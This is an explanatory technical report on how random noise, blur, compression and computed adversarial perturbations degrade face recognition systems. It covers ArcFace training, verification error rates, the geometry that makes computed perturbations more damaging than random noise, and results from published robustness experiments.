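# Noise and low image quality as threats to face recognition

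## How a face image becomes a decision, and what can degrade it

Face recognition software identifies a person from a photograph or video frame, or checks that they are who they claim to be. It is used to unlock phones, compare travellers with their passport photographs at border gates, and help police search for an unknown face among stored ones. In the first experiments in the 1960s, an operator marked the eyes, mouth and hairline on each photograph by hand, and a computer compared the distances between the marks. Neural networks now do the measuring. On standard tests with clean photographs, the best of them correctly judge whether two pictures show the same person more than 99% of the time. Accuracy can fall a long way when the picture is noisy, blurred, small or heavily compressed, sometimes even when a human can still recognise the face easily.

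### From photograph to score

A face recognition system first runs a detector, which searches the image for a face and returns a box around it. An alignment step then finds a few landmarks inside the box and uses them to rotate, scale and crop the face to a standard position. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose training method many later recognisers use, worked with five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. The recogniser, a neural network, turns this crop into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. A colour crop holds 37,632 values, so the network discards most of the picture and is trained to keep what distinguishes one person from another.

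Two embeddings $x_1$ and $x_2$ then give a score, usually their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1\cdot x_2}{\|x_1\|\,\|x_2\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is wider. The system then declares a match if the score reaches a threshold.

Poor image quality can cause a failure at any step in this chain. The detector may find no face, the landmarks may be misplaced and produce a tilted crop, or the embedding may differ from the one a clean picture would have produced. Laboratory tests often cover only the last of these failures. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a large benchmark of degraded face images by aligning clean photographs and then corrupting them. The open-source recognisers they tested therefore received correctly positioned faces, however noisy the pixels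 were. The commercial services in the same study had to find the face in the noisy picture themselves, and often returned no face at all.

### How a recogniser learns

During training, the network does a different task from the one it does in use. It has to name the person in each photograph, choosing from a fixed set of people. One of the training sets that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. The network's last layer stores a list of 512 numbers for each person, which serves as a kind of centre for that person's embeddings.

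An ordinary classifier needs each image to lie closer to its own centre than to any other, and a narrow win is enough. That is a weak guarantee for a system that will spend its working life comparing strangers. The ArcFace loss (a loss is the quantity that training drives down) demands a win by a margin:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{b_j}},\qquad a=s\cos(\theta_y+m),\qquad b_j=s\cos\theta_j$$

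This is the loss $\ell$ for a single image, and training lowers its average over a batch. The label $y$ is the true identity of the person in the image, $a$ is the score for that identity, and $b_j$ is the score for person $j$. The sum covers everyone else in the training set. The angle $\theta_y$ is between the image's embedding and the centre of the true identity, and $\theta_j$ is the angle to the centre of person $j$. The scale $s$, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, magnifies the differences between the cosines. The margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. Without $m$, the fraction is the probability the classifier assigns to the right person.

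For example, an image might lie 30 degrees from its own centre and 50 degrees from the nearest rival's. If we ignore everyone else, the two scores without the margin are 64 × 0.866 = 55.4 and 64 × 0.643 = 41.1. The right person gets a probability above 0.999999, and the loss is so close to zero that training barely changes the network. With the margin, the score is calculated as if the image lay 58.6 degrees from its own centre. The score drops to 33.3, well below the rival's, and the loss rises to about 7.8, so training keeps moving the image closer to its centre. Over a training run, Deng and colleagues observed the typical angle between an image and its own centre shrink from around 90 to around 30 degrees.

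After training, Deng and colleagues dropped the layer of centres, which was no longer needed, and kept the part of the network that computes embeddings. That part works on any face, including those of people who were not in the training data. Most recognisers in current noise experiments were trained this way. Of the nineteen open-source models that Kang and colleagues tested, seventeen used ArcFace or another classification loss with a margin.

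The loss shapes embeddings only for images like those in the training set, so it does not constrain where the network places other (out-of-distribution) images, such as faces under heavy noise. Kang and colleagues suggest this is one reason why colour shifts, which ordinary photo collections already contain, did little harm in their tests. This is plausible, but they did not retrain a model to check it. Some later losses also adjust the margin to the quality of each training image.

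### Two tasks and two kinds of error

Verification compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. Identification takes one image, the probe, and searches for a match among the enrolled people, the gallery. Older papers can use these terms differently. The first report on the Labeled Faces in the Wild test used "face verification" for searches in a fixed gallery, and the test's curators switched to the present meaning in 2014.

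A verification system can make two kinds of mistake: accepting an impostor pair (images of two different people) or rejecting a genuine pair (two images of one person). The false match rate, which older papers call the false accept rate, is the share of impostor pairs the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs it rejects. Some papers instead report the genuine accept rate, which is one minus the false non-match rate.

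Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Suppose ten genuine pairs score 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.68, 0.63, 0.57, 0.52, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.29, and ten impostor pairs score 0.41, 0.33, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, −0.02 and −0.07.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 30% |

No threshold eliminates both false matches and missed matches, because some pairs of images of the same person score lower than some pairs of different people. The best threshold depends on how serious each error would be. For unlocking a phone, the US standards institute NIST suggests it might be reasonable for a random stranger to get in once in 10,000 attempts.

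Suppose noise lowers every genuine score by 0.15 and leaves impostor scores unchanged. At the old threshold of 0.35, the false non-match rate triples to 30%. The operator can bring it back to 10% by lowering the threshold to 0.20, but the false match rate then climbs from 10% to 40%. Researchers who test the effect of noise therefore have to state how they chose the threshold. In *Analyzing the Effect of Combined Degradations on Face Recognition*, Sarıtaş and Ekenel (2024) set theirs on clean images and kept it fixed, as a deployed system normally would. For the commercial services, Kang and colleagues determined the best threshold for each dataset. Tuning the threshold on the degraded images can make a system look more accurate than it would be in use.

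Identification has its own pair of error rates. In the notation of NIST (2021), the false positive identification rate depends on the threshold and the number of people enrolled. The false negative identification rate depends on both of these and on how many of the top candidates someone examines. An investigator who sets the threshold to zero and looks through a list of candidates is running a different test from a gate that opens automatically.

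### What happens to the picture

Researchers who want to study poor images under controlled conditions usually start from good ones and spoil them. Sarıtaş and Ekenel used a standard recipe:

$$I_{LR}=\big[(I_{HR}\otimes k)\downarrow_r+\,\eta\,\big]_{JPEG}$$

The sharp image $I_{HR}$ is first blurred. The symbol $\otimes$ means that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with the weights in the kernel $k$. The arrow stands for downsampling by a ratio $r$, so a face 112 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels at a ratio of 8. Next, the additive noise $\eta$ changes each pixel by a random value. Finally, JPEG compression saves space by storing fine detail coarsely, which leaves blocky traces in the degraded image $I_{LR}$. This order roughly follows a camera, in which the lens blurs, the sensor samples and adds noise, and the software compresses. Sarıtaş and Ekenel also change the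 exposure before the blur, since surveillance pictures are often too dark or too bright.

They then enlarged the image back to the 112 by 112 pixels that the recogniser expects. This spreads each noisy pixel in a face 14 pixels wide over a patch about eight pixels wide, so the recogniser receives blotches instead of the fine grain it would receive in an experiment with noise alone.

The term "noise" covers several processes, only some of which are strictly additive. Kang and colleagues used five of these processes, each at five levels of severity. In the table, $x$ is the clean value of a pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $n$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

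| Noise | New value of the pixel | Settings, mild to severe | Strictly additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $x+n$ | $\sigma$ from 0.08 to 0.38 | Yes |
| Shot | a random photon count with mean $cx$, divided by $c$ | $c$ from 60 down to 3 | No, the spread grows with brightness |
| Speckle | $x+xn$ | $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.6 | No, it multiplies |
| Impulse | 0 or 1 at randomly chosen places, otherwise $x$ | 3% to 27% of values | No, it replaces |
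| Salt-and-pepper | 0 or 1 at randomly chosen places, otherwise $x$ | 0.01% to 0.5% of pixels, as printed | No, it replaces |

Gaussian noise is the usual model of a sensor's electronic noise. The software generates it independently of the image, so black and white pixels receive disturbances of the same typical size, although any result below 0 or above 1 is clipped to that limit. Shot noise simulates the randomness of light. When a sensor catches few photons per pixel, the count is unreliable, which is why photographs taken in dim light look grainy. Speckle noise disturbs each pixel in proportion to its brightness, so black pixels don't change. Impulse and salt-and-pepper noise replace the original values of the pixels they affect, as a transmission fault or a dead pixel would, and leave the rest of the image intact.

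Salt-and-pepper noise and impulse noise are normally two names for the same thing, and the settings listed for salt-and-pepper noise look wrong. At 0.5%, the highest density listed, it would change about 63 pixels of a 112 by 112 crop, far fewer than impulse noise changes at its mildest level. Yet all nineteen recognisers lost more accuracy to salt-and-pepper noise than to impulse noise. Most likely, the percent sign was added by mistake and the true densities ran from 1% to 50%.

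Differences in units also make studies hard to compare. Sarıtaş and Ekenel measured Gaussian noise on a scale from 0 to 255 and used standard deviations from 2 to 64. On that scale, the settings of Kang and colleagues run from about 20 to 97, so "mild" noise in their study is stronger than all but the two highest levels in Sarıtaş and Ekenel's.

### Accident, evasion and computation

Three situations can put the same kind of grain on a face image, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

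In the first case, the image is degraded without anyone intending harm, because the light is poor, the camera is cheap, or a messaging service has compressed the file twice. The user of a face recognition system wants to know its average error on the images it will actually process, and testing it on randomly corrupted images is a reasonable way to estimate that.

In the second case, somebody deliberately spoils a picture by ordinary means, for instance by submitting a blurred or grainy photograph so that a search will miss them. They need no knowledge of the recogniser. They can pick the corruption that works best and often try again, so the average error rate understates the risk. For example, if a given level of noise causes an error in 5% of random draws and each attempt is independent, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one error.

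The third situation is adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker computes values to add to the pixels so that a recogniser errs. The attacker replaces the image $x$ with $x+\delta$ and keeps $\delta$ within a size limit called the perturbation budget. One such budget is $\max_p|\delta_p|\leq\epsilon$, which means that no pixel $p$ may change by more than $\epsilon$, while others limit the total length of $\delta$. Gaussian noise is also a set of added values, but $\delta$ depends on the picture and on the recogniser or a substitute for it, because the attacker searches for the most damaging choice within the budget.

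The word "attack" fits the second and third situations but not the first, which has no attacker. A headline that a service "failed under a noise attack" may describe only a test with random grain. Kang and colleagues call random noise, blur and compression "corruptions" and treat adversarial perturbations as a separate subject on which earlier robustness studies of face recognition had concentrated.

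The attacker's aim also matters. Someone who wants to avoid recognition needs only a false non-match, but impersonating another person requires a false match with that person's enrolled face, which general image degradation is unlikely to produce.

### The Labeled Faces in the Wild test

Much of the evidence on noise comes from one set of photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, collected 13,233 images of 5,749 people from news articles on the web. Only 1,680 people appear more than once. The standard test consists of 6,000 pairs in ten subsets, each with equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs. The tester uses nine subsets to set the threshold, measures accuracy on the tenth, repeats this for every subset, and reports the mean. Developers train modern recognisers on much larger outside collections. The rules in Huang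 and Learned-Miller (2014), *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, allow this as long as nobody in the test pairs appears in the training data.

Since half the pairs match, guessing scores 50%, and accuracy is one minus the average of two error rates, the share of genuine pairs rejected and the share of impostor pairs accepted. A recogniser that rejects every pair also scores 50%, though it is useless. A score of 90% can mean that the recogniser rejects a fifth of genuine pairs and accepts no impostors. When Sarıtaş and Ekenel combined several extreme degradations, accuracy fell close to 50%. They left those combinations out of their averages because people couldn't recognise the faces either. Accuracy can also fall below 50% when a failure to find a face counts as an error, which is how Kang and colleagues scored a commercial service.

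LFW suits experiments with added noise because its photographs are already fairly good. Huang and colleagues kept only faces that an automatic detector had found, and they note that the set contains few side views and few pictures in extreme light. If a recogniser loses accuracy after a tester adds noise, the loss is therefore mostly due to the noise. However, the set is small. A recogniser with 99.8% accuracy gets about twelve pairs wrong, so the best models differ by only a few pairs, and 3,000 impostor pairs are too few to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000.

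## Theory: why computed noise does more harm than random noise of the same size

Gaussian noise and an adversarial perturbation both add a list of values to the pixels, but the perturbation does more damage than noise of the same size. This is because the score depends on tens of thousands of pixel values, and the effects of random changes to them mostly cancel.

### One direction among 37,632

Suppose the enrolled photograph stays fixed, so that the similarity score $s$ depends only on the probe $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

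$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $g$ lists how fast the score changes with each pixel value. Both $g$ and the perturbation $\delta$ hold one number for each of the $d=37{,}632$ values in a colour crop. The size of $\delta$ here means its length $\|\delta\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared values.

Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. These effects partly cancel, so the total shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma\|g\|$. The length of the noise is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, because it is computed from squares, which cannot cancel. An attacker can choose a $\delta$ of the same length in the direction opposite to $g$, so that every changed value lowers the score. The score then falls by $\sigma\sqrt d\,\|g\|$, which is $\sqrt d$, or about 194, times the standard deviation of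 the shift from random noise.

For example, suppose a genuine pair scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.35, and $\|g\|$ is 0.1 (an invented figure). Random noise with $\sigma=0.08$ has a length of about 15.5 and typically moves the score by 0.008. At this rate, the noise would cause an error only if it lowered the score by about 44 standard deviations. An attacker needs a perturbation of length 3.5, less than a quarter of the length of the noise.

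If the budget instead limits each value's change to $\epsilon$, the attacker's best choice in this approximation is to change every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, compared this kind of attack with uniform random noise. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, they found a gap of about $0.8\sqrt d$, up to constants that depend on how often the noise must succeed. For a face crop, $0.8\sqrt d$ is about 155. They also note that the gap disappears under a per-value limit if a classifier uses only one pixel, because the effects of random changes to different pixels can no longer cancel out.

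The cancellation becomes more complete as the number of inputs grows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves this for linear regression. In high dimensions, the extra error vanishes for all but an arbitrarily small fixed fraction of random perturbations, but it does not vanish for the worst perturbation.

### Why random noise still lowers genuine scores

If the linear term were the whole story, random noise would raise as many genuine scores as it lowered. The systematic loss comes from the next term of the expansion:

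$$\mathbb{E}[s(x+\delta)]\approx s(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, and $\operatorname{tr}H$ is the sum of its diagonal. Let $f(x)$ be the probe's embedding and $v$ the enrolled one, both scaled to length 1, so that $s=f\cdot v$. Since $f$ always has length 1, noise can turn it but cannot stretch it. Differentiating $f\cdot f=1$ twice then gives

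$$\operatorname{tr}H=-\|J\|_F^2\,s(x)+v\cdot b$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivative of each of the 512 embedding numbers with respect to each pixel value, and $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of these derivatives. The vector $b$ is the average sideways drift, if any, that the noise causes.

The first part pulls every score towards zero in proportion to the score's size, so a genuine pair at 0.70 loses ten times as much as an impostor pair at 0.07. If the drift is small, random noise therefore causes missed matches much more readily than false matches. The drift can raise or lower a score, and it is not mathematically guaranteed to be small.

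Noise that turns an embedding by an angle $\varphi$ in a random sideways direction multiplies the average score by $\cos\varphi$, or about $1-\varphi^2/2$. Small turns therefore lower the average score very little. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) describes a face verification scheme that uses small key-dependent shifts in angle, and it gives the same expansion. At one of its settings, a shift of 0.0235 radians (1.3 degrees) changes the cosine by only 0.00028.

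But the linear term depends only on movement in one direction, towards or away from the enrolled embedding, while the second-order loss adds up movement in all 511 sideways directions of a 512-number embedding. The table continues the invented example and assumes that the network is equally sensitive in each of these directions and that there is no drift.

| $\sigma$ | Typical random shift, first order | Average fall from 0.70, second order |
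|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.51 |

The random shift grows with $\sigma$, and the average fall grows with $\sigma^2$. At the heaviest noise level, the average fall takes the pair below the threshold, although the random shift is only a tenth of the size needed to cause an error.

This effect is easy to lose in the algebra. *Tied-Augment* (2023), on training networks to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, expands cosine similarity under Gaussian noise, and the first-order term also averages to zero. However, the derivation treats the average length of the embedding as unchanged, and so drops a term as large as the one it keeps. For a linear network, it would predict no loss of similarity, even though the noise would still change the embedding's direction. The paper calls this derivation the "worse approximation".

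### Where the approximation breaks down

Both expansions hold only near the original image. In the example, a perturbation of length 15.5 pointed against the gradient should lower the score by 1.55, from 0.70 to −0.85. A real network's gradient changes long before the perturbation reaches that length, so most strong attacks recompute it after each small step. The factor of 194 is best read as a comparison of slopes at the clean image.

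The bottom row of the table is already doubtful for random noise, because it corresponds to a turn of about 69 degrees. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) relates the average movement of an embedding under Gaussian noise to $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, but its proof requires $\sigma$ to stay below a limit that shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. This condition is only sufficient, so the approximation may hold for larger $\sigma$ in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it at the noise levels used in face benchmarks.

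Clipping also breaks the assumption that the noise has zero mean, because clipped noise can only brighten a black pixel and only darken a white one. At $\sigma=0.38$, a black pixel becomes about 0.15 brighter on average. Heavy noise therefore also reduces contrast, and that part of the change does not cancel across pixels.

A face recognition model's sensitivity to random noise also does not show how sensitive it is in the worst case. *Envisage* (2026), a paper on previewing the results of nose surgery, measured ArcFace's sensitivity by adding Gaussian noise at five strengths inside a mask on 51 face images and dividing the change in cosine similarity by the length of the noise. The median was $6\times10^{-6}$ per unit of length, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The upper end of these ratios gave a bound of about 0.12 on the change from any edit up to a length of 10,000. This bound is reasonable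 for edits that resemble random noise, but it does not cover an edit computed to change the identity, because the 255 random samples are very unlikely to include a direction close to the worst one.

### Theorems for curved boundaries

For a fixed enrolled image and threshold, verification divides all possible probes into two regions, accepted and rejected. The smallest successful attack moves the probe to the nearest point on the boundary between them. If the boundary is flat, the linear calculation is exact. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to attack for linear classifiers. Work published the following year dealt with curved boundaries.

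Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered an attacker who can combine only $m$ randomly chosen directions. Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the decision when any direction is allowed, and $r_S^*$ the shortest within the random set. For a linear classifier, they proved that with high probability

$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|\le\|r_S^*\|\le\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|$$

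The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the chosen probability, but not on $d$. The attacker is unrestricted when $m=d$. When $m=1$, the attacker has a single random direction and needs a perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt d\,\|r^*\|$. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest, which may still be too faint to see.

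The guarantee is loose for a single random direction. With two classes and the paper's failure parameter set to 0.05, the formulas give a probability of at least 70% that the required length for a face crop is between about 60 and 6,400 times $\|r^*\|$. The upper limit is high because some random directions are almost parallel to the boundary.

The result carries over to a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. In the single-direction case, the ball's radius must be at least $188{,}000\,\zeta_2$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. Because the full curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices instead, in which the boundary looked nearly flat except where three classes met.

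Their experiments test the scaling more directly. For four combinations of network and dataset, they averaged the ratio of $\|r_S^*\|$ to $\|r^*\|$ over 1,000 images and compared it with $\sqrt{d/m}$. The two agreed to within 10% on average, even when $m$ was a hundredth of $d$. This is good evidence that the scaling holds for mildly restricted attackers, but the test did not extend to a single random direction. On ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, a hundredth of the directions is still about 1,500.

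In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared small computed attacks with random noise on two ImageNet networks. They found a successful attack for 94% and 97% of the images given to the two networks. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to ten times as large as the attack. Only 2.5% of the images in one network and 1.4% in the other were misclassified even once. Their theory explains why random trials rarely find the weakness. Near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise crosses it falls exponentially with the number of input values.

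However, random noise did more harm in these tests than it would have if the boundary were perfectly flat. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny object photographs with 3,072 values each, noise ten times as long as the attack fooled the network within 2,000 tries on about 41% of the vulnerable images. With a flat boundary, such noise would have to land 5.5 standard deviations out, which should almost never happen in that many tries. The attack may have missed the nearest point on the boundary; if it was about 1.6 times longer than necessary, that would explain the CIFAR-10 result. Curvature of the boundary could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

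All of these tests used digit, traffic-sign, clothing or object classifiers. The geometry should apply to a face recogniser too, but how flat its boundaries are has to be measured.

### From errors in noise to nearby attacks

The same geometry can be run backwards, from an error rate in random noise to the distance of the nearest attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the flat case. If a classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at a distance

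$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction $\mu$ of the area to its left. For $\mu=1\%$ it is −2.33. In their example, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ implies an error at distance 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away. For a face crop at $\sigma=0.08$, the same error rate would put the nearest error at 0.19, about one eighty-third of the length of the noise. Spread evenly over the crop, that is a quarter of one grey level (out of 255) per value.

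Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the closest errors an attack could find on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images lay near the predicted line. They conclude that nearby adversarial errors can be explained without a strange boundary and should be expected from a model that sometimes fails in noise. The fit for a single image can be much worse. The model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph as a poodle, which gave a predicted distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at "poodle" succeeded at 0.189, but an attack free to choose any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

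The formula can also be wrong in the other direction when noise errors come from the second-order fall. In the invented example above, about 1% of noisy copies drop below the threshold at a $\sigma$ of about 0.28. From this, the formula gives a distance of 0.65 to the nearest error, while the linear approximation gives 3.5. Estimating a face recogniser's resistance to attack from its noise errors would be unwise without checking whether they come from the second-order fall.

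Their other result needs no assumption about the model. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is $\mu$ and below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The bound applies to images that already contain the noise, so it doesn't prove that a clean photograph has an error nearby. Real photographs may also have a structure that the general theorems leave out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, discusses a related bound for data on a high-dimensional sphere and concludes that such geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

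### Noise in different parts of the face

Franceschi and colleagues also analysed Gaussian noise that is stronger in some places than in others, and showed that its effect depends on how much of the gradient it overlaps. If noise covers one third of a face crop, and that third holds 60% of the squared length of the gradient, the noise must be about 145 times as long as the shortest attack to have a similar effect. If that third holds only 5%, the noise must be about 500 times as long.

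Ren, Zhu and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind before building a defence on the idea in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022). They picked two pairs of photographs at random from Labeled Faces in the Wild, one genuine and one impostor. In each pair they left one image clean and added Gaussian noise to the bottom, middle, top or whole of the other. They made 10,000 noisy copies for each region, all with noise of the same length, and computed the ArcFace similarity between each copy and the clean image.

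Noise at the top of the face barely moved the scores from the clean value. Noise in the middle and at the bottom spread them much more widely and shifted their peaks in opposite directions. The linear term would produce the wider spread if the gradient is larger in those regions, but it averages to zero, so it can't explain the shifted peaks. Those fit the drift $b$ in the second-order formula, which means that random noise in one part of a face can make a pair look more alike on average.

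The 10,000 samples determine the distributions precisely for these two pairs, but they provide very little evidence about faces in general. One genuine pair is enough to show that the location of noise can matter, but not that the top of the face is usually the safest place for it. The safest place might depend on hair, lighting or pose in the particular photograph. Ren and colleagues report the phenomenon in other pairs but give no figures.

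The paper gives the length of the noise as 0.04. This makes sense only as a ratio to the length of the image, which is how the paper later defines intensity. If 0.04 were an absolute length, with pixel values on a 0 to 1 scale, noise spread over a colour crop would change each value by about a twentieth of a grey level.

### How much noise is "Gaussian noise"?

Ren and colleagues also write that deep networks are "fairly robust" to perturbations such as Gaussian noise. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, present Gaussian noise as a threat to the best recognisers. In their tests, average accuracy over five noise levels ranged from 73% to 93% across models. The two claims concern very different amounts of noise. The table gives lengths for a colour crop on a 0 to 1 scale, before clipping. For the first row, the pixel values are assumed to have a root mean square of 0.5.

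| Perturbation | Length |
|---|---|
| Random, 4% of the image's length, as in Ren and colleagues | about 3.9 |
| Computed, at most 8/255 per value | at most 6.1 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.08$, the mildest level in Kang and colleagues | about 15.5 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.38$, the most severe level | about 74 |

A common perturbation budget is 8/255. Even the mildest benchmark noise is at least two and a half times as long as any perturbation this budget allows, and the most severe is at least twelve times as long. A recogniser can therefore withstand random noise as large as a typical attack and still fail on benchmark noise.

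Computed noise and random noise also cause errors in different ways. If the gradient's values are roughly normally distributed, the linear approximation gives the 8/255 attack about 60 times the effect of Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.08$. Gaussian noise would need a $\sigma$ of nearly 5 to move the score as far through the linear term, although black and white differ by only 1. When Gaussian noise does make a recogniser fail, the more likely causes are the second-order fall in genuine scores and, at high noise levels, the loss of contrast from clipping.

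## Experiments with random noise on research models and commercial services

### The first tests, 2016 to 2018

By 2016, the best neural networks came close to 100% on the LFW verification test, and researchers began to ask how well they would work on poor images. In *How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?*, Karahan, Kılınç Yıldırım and colleagues (2016) tested three networks, AlexNet, VGG-Face and GoogLeNet, on a search task. The gallery held one clean photograph of each of 4,249 people. The 3,143 probes were other photographs of people in the gallery, and the researchers added noise only to the probes. A search succeeded if the network ranked the right person first.

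GoogLeNet correctly identified 77.1% of clean probes, VGG-Face 70.1% and AlexNet 51.8%. Karahan and colleagues then added either salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 50 on the 0 to 255 scale. At the highest noise levels, the networks' accuracy fell below 6%, although people could still easily recognise the faces. A random guess would be right about once in 4,249 tries, so the noisy images still contained some usable information about identity, but far too little for a useful search.

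Karahan and colleagues also reported the cosine similarity between one noisy face and a clean photograph of the same person. For VGG-Face it was 0.79 without noise, then 0.74, 0.62, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.22 as $\sigma$ rose from 10 to 50. The second-order theory predicts that the drop grows with $\sigma^2$, so the first drop of 0.05 should become 0.20 at $\sigma=20$ and 0.45 at $\sigma=30$. The measured drops were 0.17 and 0.36, so the theory fits roughly up to $\sigma=30$, after which the curve flattens. GoogLeNet fits it badly, with a drop of 0.01 at $\sigma=10$ and 0.21 at $\sigma=20$, but a single face is weak evidence for or against the theory.

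GoogLeNet was the best of the three on clean photographs, but it lost accuracy faster than VGG-Face as Gaussian noise increased, possibly because the two networks had been trained on different collections of faces. Grm, Štruc and colleagues (2017) removed that difference in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* by training AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and a small network called SqueezeNet from scratch on the same 1.8 million photographs. They then tested the networks on LFW verification with one image of each pair degraded. VGG-Face again lost the least accuracy to noise, and GoogLeNet lost the most. The training photographs can't explain this result, so the architecture probably matters, although repeated training runs would be needed to rule out chance.

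Grm and colleagues used Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ from 20 to 200 and salt-and-pepper noise on 2% to 50% of pixels. They chose the threshold by the LFW protocol. If they chose it separately at each noise level, a system with a fixed threshold would have done worse. JPEG compression did almost no harm until the lowest quality setting, where each block of 8 by 8 pixels becomes a single colour.

Both studies also covered parts of the face. VGG-Face fell from 70.1% to 6.3% when Karahan and colleagues covered the eyes and eyebrows, to 20.7% when they covered the nose, and to 37.0% when they covered the mouth. Grm and colleagues also found that the region around the eyes mattered most. Ren and colleagues found that noise at the top of the face barely changed ArcFace scores. This is compatible with the other two studies because the eyes are near the middle of an ArcFace crop and the top is mostly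 forehead.

In *Noise-resistant network* (2017), Ding, Cheng and colleagues proposed a small face recognition network designed to tolerate noise. It combines coarse and fine features, and they reported that it beat two comparison networks on noisy faces.

### Bit flips and a rising threshold

In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Goswami, Ratha and colleagues tested four neural networks and one commercial program that did not use deep learning. They used 4,688 frontal photographs of 293 people from the PaSC database and 858 photographs of 518 people from the MEDS database, and distorted a random half of the images in each. One distortion flipped one of the three most significant bits of randomly chosen pixels, which changes a value on the 0 to 255 scale by 128, 64 or 32. This report counts that distortion as random noise because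 they did not compute it from the recogniser, although they call it an adversarial attack.

The table gives the genuine accept rate at a false match rate of 1%.

| System | MEDS, original | MEDS, bit flips | PaSC, original | PaSC, bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial program | 24.1% | 14.5% | 40.3% | 19.1% |
| OpenFace | 66.7% | 43.8% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| VGG-Face | 78.4% | 45.0% | 54.3% | 1.3% |
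| LightCNN | 89.3% | 71.5% | 60.1% | 29.5% |
| L-CSSE | 89.1% | 83.4% | 61.2% | 36.9% |

VGG-Face's performance on PaSC fell almost to chance. It accepted 1.3% of genuine pairs at a setting where random scoring would accept 1%.

Lower genuine scores alone are unlikely to have caused this drop. PaSC comparisons match one set of images against another, and if the distorted half was split evenly between the sets, about a quarter of the comparisons involved two clean images. At the old threshold, VGG-Face would still have accepted 54.3% of the genuine pairs among them, or about 13.6% of all genuine pairs. The overall rate could fall to 1.3% only if the threshold rose, which happens at a fixed 1% false match rate when impostor pairs score higher. Most likely, the same kind of noise in two images of different people gave them similar embeddings. Noise in both images can therefore produce false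 matches, which the theory for a noisy probe and a clean enrolled photograph does not cover.

The paper's text understates VGG-Face's losses. In a passage about PaSC, Goswami and colleagues write that black grid lines, another of their distortions, lowered VGG-Face's performance by 28.1 points. That figure matches their MEDS results, where performance fell from 78.4% to 50.3%. On PaSC, it fell by 51.1 points. They also report a loss of about 29 points under noise for both OpenFace and VGG-Face, which is correct for OpenFace on PaSC but doesn't match VGG-Face's results on either database.

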